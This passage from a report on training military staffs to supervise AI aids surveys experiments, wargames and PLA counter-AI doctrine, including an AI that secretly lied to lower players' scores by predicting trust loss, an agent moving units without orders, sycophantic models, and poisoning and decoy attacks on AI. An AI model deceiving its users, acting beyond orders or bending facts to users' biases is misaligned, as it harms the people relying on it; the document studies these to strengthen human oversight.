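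For ten rounds the AI gave honest answers, which were right 75% of the time. Then, without telling the players, it began trying to lower their score. It chose when to lie by predicting how each lie would affect the team's trust. When it lied, it backed the answer of the player with the best record so far, if that answer was wrong, so that the player and the AI appeared to confirm each other.

Thirteen teams faced an attacker that used a machine-learning model to predict their trust, and their scores fell significantly. The other 12 teams faced a simpler attacker, and their scores fell less, by an amount that could have been due to chance. Players gave the AI fewer points as the machine-learning attack continued, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the players became distrustful only after significant harm. The players also did not learn to rely more on their best teammate, which matters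 for officers because one who abandons a hostile aid still needs to know whose judgement should replace it.

These players had nearly ideal conditions for noticing deception because they found out the truth after every question, but nobody had warned them that the AI might start deceiving them. The experiment had no teams whose AI stayed honest throughout, so tiredness or harder questions may explain part of the decline. An AI that was simply less accurate would also have lowered scores, though the difference between the two attackers suggests that the choice of lies mattered. The attack lasted until the end of the game, so the experiment does not show whether trust would have recovered.

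*Position* (2025) argues that an attack limits its own effect if a few obvious errors destroy users' trust. The attacker in the trivia game avoided this by weighing each lie against the loss of trust it would cause. Officers who have practised only with obvious errors would be poorly prepared for an attacker like this.

### Training people for a hijacked teammate

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) came closer to a military setting in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. In each of 30 teams, one participant planned a drone's route and another photographed targets. Both participants believed an AI was flying the drone, but the pilot was a researcher in another room following a script. Teams trained for about 70 minutes and then flew five 40-minute missions.

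Ten teams had basic training. Ten had "calibration" training, which described the pilot as unfinished and prone to mistakes, showed it failing to respond, and encouraged people to keep trying. The last ten had "coordination" training, in which the pilot set an example by promptly passing on and asking for information.

Coordination training helped teams overcome the pilot's failures and photograph targets faster. Calibration training did not help teams overcome those failures, although the researchers had expected it to. Neither type of training helped more than basic training when equipment failed, for example when a screen lost its flight data. Those failures required people to find new routes for information, which none of the training had covered.

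On a single question about trust, teams with calibration training gave the pilot steadier ratings over the five missions than the others did, but a longer questionnaire showed no such difference. It is also unclear whether steady trust was desirable. In the last mission, a simulated hijacker sent the drone towards an enemy position while the pilot claimed to be on course, and participants answered the final trust question soon afterwards. People who have learned to expect harmless malfunctions could easily explain a hijacking as another one. Participants also could not fly the drone themselves, so distrusting the pilot would have helped them less than it would help an officer who could stop using an aid.

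Johnson and colleagues grouped the hijacking with two failures in which the pilot misunderstood its instructions, and did not report separately how many teams caught it or how long they took. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* used a similar hijacking but left it out of the analysis because it happened only once, which is understandable statistically. Neither experiment therefore shows whether training helps teams catch a hijacking, the question of most interest to a defence school.

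*An Investigation into the Information Requirements for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Crew* (Liggett, Venero and Thomas, 2017) tested alerts on five two-person drone crews during simulated cyberattacks. The alerts improved performance at both levels of attack. However, the sample was small, and an attack that evades detection will not trigger an alert.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

Officers often learn the result of a decision only after many other decisions have also affected it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval game. Twenty-six people each played six games that counted, commanding a carrier group with five aircraft for up to seven minutes per game. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. The player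 then had 30 seconds to decide.

The defence adviser tended to recommend launching aircraft immediately and together, but players scored better if they waited and sent them gradually. The timing of attacks mattered less. After a bad game, however, players often delayed their attacks, against the attack adviser's usual recommendation, and largely kept following the defence advice, which was hurting their scores more.

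Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser. They infer the blame mainly from changes in tactics, but a player might have held back an attack to keep aircraft in reserve. The game also showed a running score, and no group received full feedback after each decision, so the experiment does not prove that the delay in feedback caused the mistake. Half of the players saw how confident each adviser was, but the analysis does not separate them from the rest, so it cannot show whether seeing this helped.

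The pattern is still worrying, because an enemy who corrupts one aid could lead a staff to abandon a different one. A replay that traces a loss to particular recommendations, like the Navy's replays after the Vincennes, might prevent this. Officers would need it soon after the exercise, before they settle on their own explanation.

The order in which people see good and bad advice may also affect how much they rely on an AI. Parakh and Feigh cite a study in which people who saw a correct suggestion first relied on the AI more, and showed stronger automation bias, than those who first saw a wrong one. Instructors who show a class an aid working well for a week before it fails may have more overreliance to correct.

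### From the laboratory to a headquarters

The experiments differ from an officer's job in who took part, how long they trained and how the errors arose.

| Study | Participants | Training or experience before the test | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 144 students | Instructions and five minutes' practice | Script |
| Bahner and colleagues | 24 engineering students | Two sessions of up to four hours, including practice with the aid | Script |
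| Johnson and colleagues | 60 people from a university and its surroundings | 70 minutes | Script, including one hijacking |
| Puppart and Aru | 36 school pupils | A text of about four minutes | ChatGPT's own errors, selected by researchers |
| Musaffar and colleagues | 75 students | Ten rounds with an honest AI | An attacker that adapted to the team |

Officers may do better than these participants because they know their work and take its consequences seriously, or worse because they are tired, have less time, and have used the aid successfully for months. The pilots' results suggest that professional experience does not remove automation bias.

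None of these studies shows that the effects of training last until an officer's next posting. Bahner and colleagues tested students on the day they practised with the aid, and the other training studies also measured short-term effects.

Skitka's students could also resolve any conflict by checking gauges they knew were right, but an officer under attack may have no such display.

No experiment described here combines serving officers, different kinds of training and an adversary. Such an experiment could randomly assign students at several staff colleges to three courses of equal length. One group would learn about automation bias and the aid's known weaknesses. Another would also practise with random failures, and the last would face deceptions by a human opponent who watches how they respond. All three groups would then use a working aid and several separate sensors against a new opponent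 using a method none of them had met. Some officers in each group would face no attack, to test whether training had made them reject a sound aid.

As in the West Point experiment, the researchers would record each officer's judgement before and after the advice. They would also record when the officer first looked for contrary evidence, overrode the aid or abandoned it. After the attack stopped, they would need to check whether officers started using the aid again. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) adds over-reliance and under-reliance together to check that a remedy for one does not worsen the other. A military version should weight each error by the harm it would do. Testing other officers from the same courses six months later would show how much of the benefit remained.

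The first deception would be the fairest test, because experiencing it might teach the untrained officers what the others already knew, as the first missed alarm did in the spacecraft experiment. If it fooled 40% of officers from one course and 25% from another, the researchers would need about 150 officers from each course for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three courses would require about 450 officers for one test date, nearly twice the number of cadets in the West Point experiment, plus others who face no attack.

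## Wargames and staff trials with a working AI aid

Military colleges and the US Air Force now give officers working AI aids in wargames and staff trials. In a wargame, players make the decisions for one side in a simulated conflict, and umpires or software work out the results. Wargames are closer to the conditions of a headquarters than laboratory experiments are, because the players do work much like their own and the aid makes its own mistakes instead of following a researcher's script. But few organisers have set out to measure how well officers supervise the aid, and much of the evidence comes from what people in the room happened to notice.

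### Two games at the Army War College

On 18 July 2025 the US Army War College ran a wargame set in the Pacific for officers on a course for theatre-level staffs. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Instructors at first discouraged the team from using it because of lessons from earlier games. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, recount that the team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the instructors allowed it, which was still early in the game.

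Donovan's first plan looked sound but did not account for the limits on the team's resources. The players realised this only half an hour into the game. Even then, one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

That player knew about the contrary evidence and set it aside, which is strong automation bias. Wilcox and Metcalf also think the whole team showed anchoring, in which a first proposal limits what people consider afterwards. Anchoring is hard to cure by overriding, because a staff can reject one detail after another and still be working from the machine's proposal.

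The team did find the flaw on its own, though. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how long a team without Donovan took to find the flaws in its own plan, and people become attached to plans they wrote themselves. The game is good evidence that an officer can defer to an aid despite a known error, but much weaker evidence that the aid made this team slower than it would otherwise have been.

Earlier that month, on 1 July, students training as Army strategists used Donovan in an exercise about a Chinese cyberattack. They had to propose an American response. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, and Donovan never raised it. The material Donovan had, which was the scenario and the students' papers, didn't mention Taiwan either.

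The facilitator noticed that Taiwan was missing and remarked that students had been leaving it out ever since it dropped out of the news. The aid therefore probably did not cause the omission, but it did not correct it either. This kind of error is especially hard for a supervisor to catch, because the students had also overlooked Taiwan and had no reason to find the aid's answer incomplete.

The exercise doesn't support Wilcox and Metcalf's broad conclusion that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. Taiwan is a familiar subject in discussions of a crisis with China, and they do not describe anyone asking Donovan what else might matter. They call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and it comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that much stronger models have since overtaken. The faults they list in calculation, geography and memory show what officers had to watch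 for in 2025.

The students also departed from the AI's first recommendation in one important way, by making their final proposal far less aggressive. They may have had good reason. In the podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), the wargame researcher Jacquelyn Schneider discusses a tendency of AI models to choose escalation when the stakes are open-ended. The same tool anchored one group of officers but not another, and two games are too few to explain why.

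### Thinking first, and breaking the model

Wilcox and Metcalf advise officers to spend time on a problem before consulting the AI. A staff that has already listed its aircraft, fuel and missiles can compare them with the machine's plan. The July game suggests delay alone is not enough, because the team had to wait for permission to use Donovan and still anchored on its output. It would probably help more if the team had to write down its own estimate first and keep it from Donovan, which might repeat it.

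Their other main suggestion is to "break models in training", pushing a tool until it fails while the officers watch. An instructor might halve the fuel in a scenario and see whether the plan changes. This takes little effort and, unlike a seeded failure, which an instructor invents, it shows officers a real weakness of the tool they will use.

Lessons about a model's faults go out of date when the model changes, so schools would need to repeat the exercise with each new model and tell officers which of the old faults were gone.

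Wilcox and Metcalf also propose that staff stop using an aid as soon as it begins to weaken their understanding of the plan, and work without it until they understand the plan again. This rule does not require officers to estimate the chance of an attack, which they can rarely do well. A commander can apply it by asking a planner to explain the plan with the screen off.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

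The US Air Force got much more favourable results from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first of these short trials took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools for each of the next two trials.

DASH 2, held in the summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a known target. Developers watched crews do this by hand and then had two weeks to build software to help them. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it on speed, number of options and quality. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people.

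In DASH 3, held in September, American, Canadian and British personnel and the AI tools had to draft whole courses of action. Some problems were standard, such as rerouting aircraft after an attack on their base, but another involved protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that assessors judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote.

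| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Draft a course of action |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quality | Software about as accurate as people | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

The DASH 3 comparison was hard on the human participants. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said the organisers had deliberately taken participants outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone got about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which the best software retained but people forgot. The exercise used unclassified data in place of the figures participants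 knew from their jobs.

The best tool's developers had also helped it by putting all the data into a consistent format and reworking the written guidance so that the software could use it. The 97% figure is for one of several tools, and neither account gives figures for the others. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

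### The plans that did not work

Some of the software's suggestions in DASH 2 were unusable. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, told The War Zone that a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). He thought two weeks had been too short to build in checks. In another case, only 70% of an algorithm's recommendations were valid, although a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%.

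An officer who knows the weapon and has looked at the weather can catch the infrared error in seconds. The volume of output is a bigger obstacle. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of each 300 would be unusable. Checking all 300 at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours. In practice the software would have to rank them and the officer would look at only the top few, so he or she would not see a good plan ranked 200th.

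DASH 3 did not establish whether the tools had learned to deal with cloud. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff announced its effects, for example by telling participants that an airfield had closed. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but 3% of even the best tool's plans were not viable.

The published results also omit how often officers recognised a bad plan, which is the most important measure for training. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, began as a sceptic and came to trust tools whose output was "about 80% solutions". That trust seems reasonable for a first draft, but rising trust during a trial is a good result only if it rises more for good tools than for bad ones, and the accounts do not separate the two.

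### What a better aid does to the cost of overriding

Suppose an officer must either accept the aid's plan or discard it and have the staff write another. On the DASH 3 figures, the aid's plan starts with a 97% chance of being valid, and the staff's plan would have a 48% chance. The officer should therefore override the aid only if a warning sign lowers the chance that its plan is valid below 48%. To do that, the sign would have to be about 35 times as likely to appear with a bad plan as with a good one. Finding that the plan relies on a refuelling aircraft that does not exist would meet that standard, whereas a feeling that the plan is odd would not.

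If the aid and the staff are each right 70% of the time, any genuine warning sign is enough to justify replacing the aid's plan with the staff's own, ignoring the time a new plan takes. If an adjustment raises the aid to 90% and the staff stay at 70%, the sign must be about four times as likely to appear with a bad plan as with a good one.

The required ratio of 35 depends heavily on how poorly people did on unfamiliar problems. If experienced planners got 85% of familiar problems right, a sign six times as likely to appear with a bad plan as with a good one would justify overriding an aid that is right 97% of the time. A staff out of practice at planning by hand would need a stronger sign.

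Replacing a plan by hand took about 19 minutes in DASH 3, so an officer with ten minutes left cannot do it. The officer can ask the software for another option, which takes seconds. This works if the fault was limited to one plan. If the aid has failed to account for the cloud, or an enemy has given it a false target, the next option will probably have the same fault. An officer should therefore work out why a plan is bad before asking for a replacement.

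Nguyen describes repairing the plan, which often takes even less effort. Repair keeps the good parts, but also any mistake nobody has noticed.

None of this justifies accepting everything from an aid with a 97% record. Assessors measured whether plans could work, not whether they were lawful or wise, and the tools had data that people had verified. Undue caution can also deprive people of useful help. The War Zone describes an earlier trial of AI in fighter cockpits in which a pilot switched the aid off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

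### Officers who corrected the aid

The US Army Command and General Staff College ran the wargame with the most detailed record of officers overruling an AI. On 12 November 2025, 32 officers, some from allied countries, fought a simulated war in the Indo-Pacific using a language-model agent. The agent mainly adjudicated (worked out the results of each side's moves), but it also flagged problems and suggested what information the commander would need. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes how the officers checked the agent.

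The officers entered their moves in a spreadsheet, and the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words with tables of losses and supplies. They then held a "validation huddle" of 60 to 90 seconds, in which they could question the result, change it or ask for a recalculation. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated enemy missile salvos, and corrected overly optimistic loss estimates. They also stopped the agent from moving supply units without orders, and restated the situation when it ran out of memory.

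They could do this partly because the instructors had prepared tables to check against, which gave the probability that a missile would destroy its target. A staff reviewing a plan for an unfamiliar war usually has no such standard, which is the difficulty Bainbridge identified in industrial plants.

The officers had also received two hours of instruction, which included overriding the AI's output. One of them, Captain Regina Ebell, said in the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* that the most valuable lesson was not to accept the first answer. Ebell had helped build the agent, and officers who receive a finished product from a supplier may know less about where it goes wrong.

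In the sixth turn, the agent identified a critical fuel shortage at a staging base before the officers planning supplies had noticed it. A staff that had dismissed the agent after its mistakes about missiles would have missed that warning, so trust in an aid has to vary with the task.

The article's figures are less useful than its examples. The two groups completed nine turns between them in under three hours, while teams without AI completed one or two. Groups with AI identified 40% more risks and possible developments, but the article does not show that the extra ones mattered. It includes no count of the corrections and no estimate of how many errors the officers missed. At about 240 words a minute, one person would need three to five minutes to read the agent's report, so the officers must have read it before the huddle, divided it among themselves or skimmed it. All six authors taught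 or studied at the college, and they want AI in all its planning exercises.

### When officers use the aid, and when they don't

Marine Corps colleges have studied which officers choose to consult an aid. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) examined four exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in 2024–25, in which a few students could choose to use a language model. Surveys and usage data showed that these students used it most in mission analysis, the early stage when a staff works out what its task involves.

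Students also used the aid more outside their own specialty, where they were less equipped to override it. An Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when he had to plan something like supplies or information operations. This is understandable, because an expert learns little from a basic answer, but an officer who could have spotted a bad artillery plan might have missed a bad supply plan.

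In small groups, students often asked one another instead of the AI. Chapa and Cantu see this as a reason to build mandatory AI checkpoints into planning. The students' behavior could reflect algorithm aversion, but they may have been getting better answers from colleagues. Usage data cannot distinguish between these explanations without a record of whether the AI's answers or the students' were correct.

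At the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School, whose students are more junior, students built ten planning tools that their classmates used in exercises in early 2026. One tool cut the time needed to draw command diagrams from hours to less than 30 minutes, so teams could compare several arrangements instead of presenting one. *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction*, by Aich, reports that students who were good planners quickly noticed false information and weak assumptions, while weaker planners struggled to do so and were tempted to assume that a polished product was sound.

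Aich taught the course and reports observations rather than measurements, but they fit the Patriot evidence that adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise. The students had learned to plan without AI before they used it. If Aich is right, a school that introduces the aid before teaching the planning process will produce officers who cannot tell when the aid is wrong.

Other work has produced less evidence about supervision. Two officers at the U.S. Naval War College built an AI tool in 2026 to show commanders their possible moves and an enemy's replies, but there appear to be no public figures on how often commanders took its advice. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that NATO's headquarters used Maven in exercises before the alliance declared its system fully operational in August 2026, but there appear to be no public figures for those exercises either.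 Brigadier General Tracy, president of Marine Corps University, is moving its teaching towards classified wargames and experiments with AI. These could use the real performance data that DASH lacked, though outsiders would probably see fewer of the results.

### What a wargame can and cannot show

Wargames are good at showing how a team reasons. A table of right and wrong answers would have recorded the War College team's error but not the remark that explained it. Wargames also show who speaks up, whom the others believe and whether anyone rechecks the data, all of which mattered on the Vincennes.

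Wargames and staff trials are a poor way to measure error rates. If one team in one game defers to a bad plan, the true rate among similar teams could be anything from about 3% to 100%. Counting each officer separately does not help much, because officers within a team influence one another. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article by a wargame designer, explains that games with human players are expensive and usually run only once or twice with one group. AI can now play a scenario thousands of times to show how it might turn out, but those runs do not show how officers would treat advice.

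The U.S. Naval War College's *U.S. Naval Forces Europe & Africa Launches Euro-Atlantic War Game 2026* describes a game designed to be run several dozen times so that analysts can compare the runs. The same approach would suit trials of AI aids. If teams accepted a bad plan in 9 of 36 runs, the true rate would probably lie between 14% and 41%, provided each run had new players. That range is wide, but the college could begin to test Wilcox and Metcalf's advice by having half the teams write their own estimate before consulting the aid.

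Poor records limit what the military can learn from the wargames it does run. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* says that the Pentagon's wargames lack measures of effectiveness and that its central archive is full of half-documented exercises. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* concedes that experiments with AI in wargames are "weakly instrumented" and yield too little comparative evidence. Scale AI sells Donovan and wants the military to use more AI, so it has an interest in calling for more experiments, but its critics would agree on this point.

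### Recording each override

A game could collect much better evidence with a simple log. Before the aid answers, the team writes one line on what it intends to do. The log then records the time, the aid's recommendation, whether the team accepted, changed or overrode it or abandoned the aid, and a one-sentence reason. Afterwards, umpires judge whether the recommendation was sound given the information available at the time, which guards against the hindsight bias that Hawley saw in the Patriot inquiry.

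Some of the events in these games would appear as follows.

| Event | Response | Reason recorded | What umpires would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan ignores resource limits | One player defends it after the flaw emerges | "The machine said it was okay" | When the team could first have known |
| Loss estimates too optimistic | Officers correct them | Missile probability tables | Whether the correction was right |
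| Taiwan missing from the advice | None | None | That the aid and the team both missed it |

The reasons officers give for their decisions show which decisions came from checking. An officer who rejects a sound plan because of a mistaken fuel figure needs different training from one who rejects it because he or she distrusts AI aids. An officer who makes the right decision by luck also needs different training from one who checked.

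If officers had to give a written reason only for overrides, a tired officer would find it easier to accept a recommendation than to override it. Teams should therefore also explain a random sample of the recommendations they accept, perhaps one in five. The log will still miss anything left out of the aid's advice, because there is no recommendation to accept or override. Umpires can catch these omissions by listing beforehand what a good staff ought to raise, then noting who raises each item and when.

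Keeping such a log takes effort, and Turn Zero notes that organisers often dropped the data collection plan first. AI can now record what players say and do. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a planned competition in which players will face an AI-controlled enemy and get a language-model tool for reviewing their games. Such a tool could draft the log, but a person would need to check the draft against a recording, since the tool could be wrong about why a team made its choice.

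## Exercises in which the AI is deceived or cut off

The staffs who used Donovan and the Air Force's DASH tools dealt with mistakes the software made on its own. A field exercise can add an opponent who causes mistakes with decoys, false signals or jamming while the staff are fighting a battle.

One such exercise took place at Zhurihe, a training base in Inner Mongolia. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has been building up the base since 1994 to rival the US Army's National Training Center, according to the Taiwanese officer 葛 (2018) in *從朱日和跨越系列軍演淺談合成旅(營)作戰指揮與戰術運用*. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, a November 2025 Defense One article by Peter Singer and Tye Graham, describes the exercise but does not date it.

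In darkness, the Blue force fired repeatedly at what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as the Red force's artillery, and seemed to hit it. Blue's guns then began to move, because firing reveals a gun's position and draws return fire. The controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. Red's commander explained that the range was full of decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real units and troops. By firing at the decoys, Blue had revealed its guns' positions to Red.

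A wrong engagement here harmed the side that fired, whereas in the earlier air-defence example it harmed whoever was in the aircraft. Suppose a salvo destroys a real enemy gun half the time, but firing it gives the enemy a 30% chance of destroying the gun that fired. If all guns are equally valuable, firing benefits Blue only when the target is more than 60% likely to be real. An officer who thinks that firing at a decoy only wastes a few shells will fire too readily.

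### Who was in training

In Chinese exercises, Red is the PLA and Blue plays its opponent, the reverse of the American convention, as Logan (2017) explains in *The Evolution of the PLA's Red-Blue Exercises*. The exercise therefore gave Red practice in deceiving an AI-assisted headquarters, and any practice that Blue's officers got in supervising their own aid was a by-product.

Defense One does not report whether anyone had warned Blue's officers, what they saw on their screens or whether any of them had doubts. It is also unclear whether the decoys fooled the software, the people or both. The story is fair evidence that decoys can beat a headquarters that uses AI, but the AI was not necessarily the weak point, since a good dummy gun might also have fooled an analyst with binoculars. The controllers could have tested this by running the same night again with a Blue staff that had no AI.

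A practice enemy also has to put testing the trainees ahead of winning. Xinmin Evening News (2025) describes a Chinese battalion, formed in 2018 to play the enemy side, Blue, whose soldiers entered their first exercise anxious not to lose. One crew stayed hidden while its own side fell into disorder, then ambushed several Red vehicles. The controllers criticised the whole battalion for not using the tactics it should have and not properly testing the unit in training. A Blue force that deceives an AI aid to win may repeat one trick that works, which would teach the other side little.

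### Data, algorithms and computing power

Zhurihe fits a wider scheme that Chinese writers call counter-AI warfare. Defense One summarises it from a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission. The scheme divides an enemy's AI into three targets.

Attacks on data corrupt the AI's training data or inputs. They include junk and poisoned data, as well as coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look like another to radar, cameras and heat sensors. Some also copy the vibration of an engine. Attacks on algorithms exploit weak points in the model, for example with inputs that send it on fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power can be physical, such as a missile strike that destroys a data centre, or electronic, such as a flood of electromagnetic noise that gives the enemy's computers so much to process that they fall behind.

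That last method falls between denial and deception. The aid still works and may still be accurate, but its queue grows. The officer is then likely to spend less time on each recommendation, so an attack on the computers may also weaken the officer's review.

The PLA Daily article argued that the most reliable approach is to attack all three targets at once. A staff that had only practised against attacks on each target separately would find this hard. For example, an officer who suspects a decoy will want to check a second sensor, but the enemy may have jammed the link to it.

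The newspaper had published most of these ideas years earlier. In February 2020, PLA Daily (2020) urged the PLA to build advantages in data, computing power and algorithms, the three things the later scheme attacks. That May, another writer in PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms based on big data remain vulnerable to poisoned data, and that human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews about 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. Some warned that enemy deception and camouflage mix true and false data, which are hard to tell apart. Takagi, a Japanese colonel, concludes that the PLA is well aware of AI's weaknesses.

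An article in PLA Daily (April 2021) is the most useful to an instructor. It describes how the Allies hid their plan to land in Normandy in 1944. They sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped. The article predicts that this kind of deception will be used against machines as well as people, and advises officers to collect data from several sources and verify them repeatedly.

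The example is more useful than the advice to verify repeatedly. A German analyst who counted flights, then targets, then bombs would have found that all three pointed to Calais, because the Allies had staged them all. Repeated verification helps only when at least one source measures something the enemy did not stage.

### Practising the override

In April 2025, Defense One reports, PLA Daily warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and can amplify biases in an AI's training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations and holding wargames between people and machines, so that officers practise spotting bad advice and overriding it. Later commentary described wargames in which instructors can see when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and hear the officer explain why.

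This is close to the override log proposed for wargames. The spacecraft experiment supports it, since practice with missed alarms helped there. The commentary also calls for "cognitive consistency" between the operator and the tool. If this means that the two should tend to agree, it is a weaker idea, because their agreement is most valuable when they reach it separately.

Officers also need practice at accepting good advice. One Chinese drill seems to allow for this. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment put real and fake targets on its range, and the pilots had to tell them apart. In such a drill, an instructor can count both the decoys that pilots attacked and the real targets they dismissed. Defense One gives neither figure.

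Planning aids need a different kind of deception drill, because the user may be the source of the error. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu) reports that a June 2026 article in PLA Daily warned of AI models that change the facts to suit their users' biases. An instructor could give two planning teams the same evidence but opposite hunches about where the enemy will attack, then compare the aid's answers to each team.

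### What official accounts can establish

PLA Daily publishes nothing without authorisation, as Lim (2026) points out in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Lim, a professor of international relations in Tokyo, searched more than 145,000 of its articles by keyword. The number of articles asserting that human commanders keep the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim treats such counts as evidence of what the institution has publicly committed to, not of what its officers privately believe.

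By the same standard, an article that recommends practising overrides shows that the PLA approves of the idea, but not that any brigade does it. SCSP's *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024) makes a similar point about a related field, warning that there is often a significant gap between PLA doctrine and what its forces can do.

Accounts of particular exercises need more caution because many read like lessons. PLA Daily (2021) describes Zhao Zhi, an artillery squad leader who was sure that the squad had hidden its gun well and was astonished when it failed the test. Examiners had previously photographed guns from drones with ordinary cameras, but this time they used infrared, which showed the gun's engine through the camouflage net. The squad passed after a month of trials. The story correctly teaches supervisors that a change of sensor can expose a disguise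 the first sensor missed. But the newspaper picks stories for their moral, so its account doesn't show how many squads failed and learned nothing.

Some reports may also be untrue. *從中共內蒙閱兵探討實戰化訓練成效之研究* (2017), by 高, a Taiwanese major, described faked training as a standing problem that the PLA was trying to cure, partly by judging exercises on how units performed instead of only on who won. Lim notes that disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the problem has evidently lasted. Outsiders can seldom check the reports. Official records from Zhurihe are mostly closed, so 林 had to study the base from open sources in *從中共朱日和聯戰演訓基地對臺針對性作為論我因應之道* (2016).

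The controllers probably have good data. Soldiers at Zhurihe wear helmets with sensors like those in laser tag, which release coloured smoke when someone "kills" them, according to The War Zone's *When You Get "Killed" In A Chinese Wargame Smoke Pops Out*. Controllers presumably have to calculate hits by distant artillery. "More than half" of Blue's fire units may therefore be an exact count, an estimate or a figure that suited the story. The US Air Force's accounts of its own DASH trials call for the same caution, although they included more numbers.

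Lim also points out that false data can come from one's own side, which a deception drill can easily miss. Officers who fear punishment may exaggerate their units' readiness, and a planning aid that draws on their reports will then recommend attacks those units cannot carry out. Lim found well over a hundred articles that discussed both AI and data integrity, but none that linked bad military data to pressure on officers to misreport. Aids that work from sensors are much less exposed to this problem. An exercise could test for it by having one battalion report twice the fuel it has.

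### Attacks on the AI and attacks on the links

An exercise that only jams a headquarters' radios is an outage drill, even if its title mentions AI. The Chinese examples differ in what was attacked.

| Exercise or drill | What the opponent or examiner attacked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery battle at Zhurihe | Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting | Blue fired at decoys and lost more than half its fire units |
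| Drone regiment, 2023 | Pilots' ability to recognise targets | Pilots sorted real targets from fake ones |
| Artillery squad's test | The squad's camouflage | The squad failed, then passed a month later |
| Rocket Force exercises | Launch sites, networks and the radio spectrum | Blue struck as soon as a brigade had raised its missiles |

Only the first of these exercises involved deceiving an AI-assisted staff. The last comes from PLA Daily (2021), which describes a base that used to help visiting missile brigades and now does all it can to stop them launching. Visiting commanders know to expect trouble but not what form it will take. That is a sensible amount of warning for a deception exercise too, because officers who know the exact trick only have to recognise it, and an exercise for officers who expect nothing mainly measures their surprise.

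These accounts can't show what American, British, NATO, Australian, Israeli or Ukrainian staffs practise. Defense One urges American units to give the troops who play the enemy in training AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception kits, and to put real and fake targets into every major exercise. This implies that in late 2025 not every major American exercise had them. The Pentagon's SABER programme sends specialists to attack AI systems, but mainly to test them.

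Several Western officers have proposed using such tricks against an enemy. *Leveraging Multi-Domain Military Deception to Expose the Enemy in 2035*, by the American lieutenant colonel Pikner (2021), proposes using deception to make an enemy reveal itself, which is what Red did at Zhurihe. *Like Moths to a False Flame*, by the US Army captain Dolan (2025), recommends deception as protection against the fast, sensor-led targeting seen in Ukraine. In Taiwan, 張's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* urges the navy to use polluted data and decoys against China's AI. All three want their own side to do the deceiving, but a force that adopts the idea can also run a defensive exercise with little extra effort, provided it gives the staff being deceived as much attention as the people setting out the decoys.

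Jacob Simpson's 2020 article in The Forge describes a slower attack. If an enemy's AI flags a sudden rise in Australian transport flights as a sign of attack, Australia could keep its flights just below the level that triggers a warning, or raise them a little each week until the AI treats the higher number as normal. A two-week exercise cannot reproduce months of this, but instructors can give the staff a false history at the start and see whether anyone asks when the normal level last changed.

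### Training for an outage

An outage drill is easier to build than a deception drill because the instructor only has to cut the link, but it is hard to make the outage resemble what an enemy would do. Cutting the link from nine o'clock until noon tests whether the staff can work by hand for a morning, while intermittent jamming also tests their judgement.

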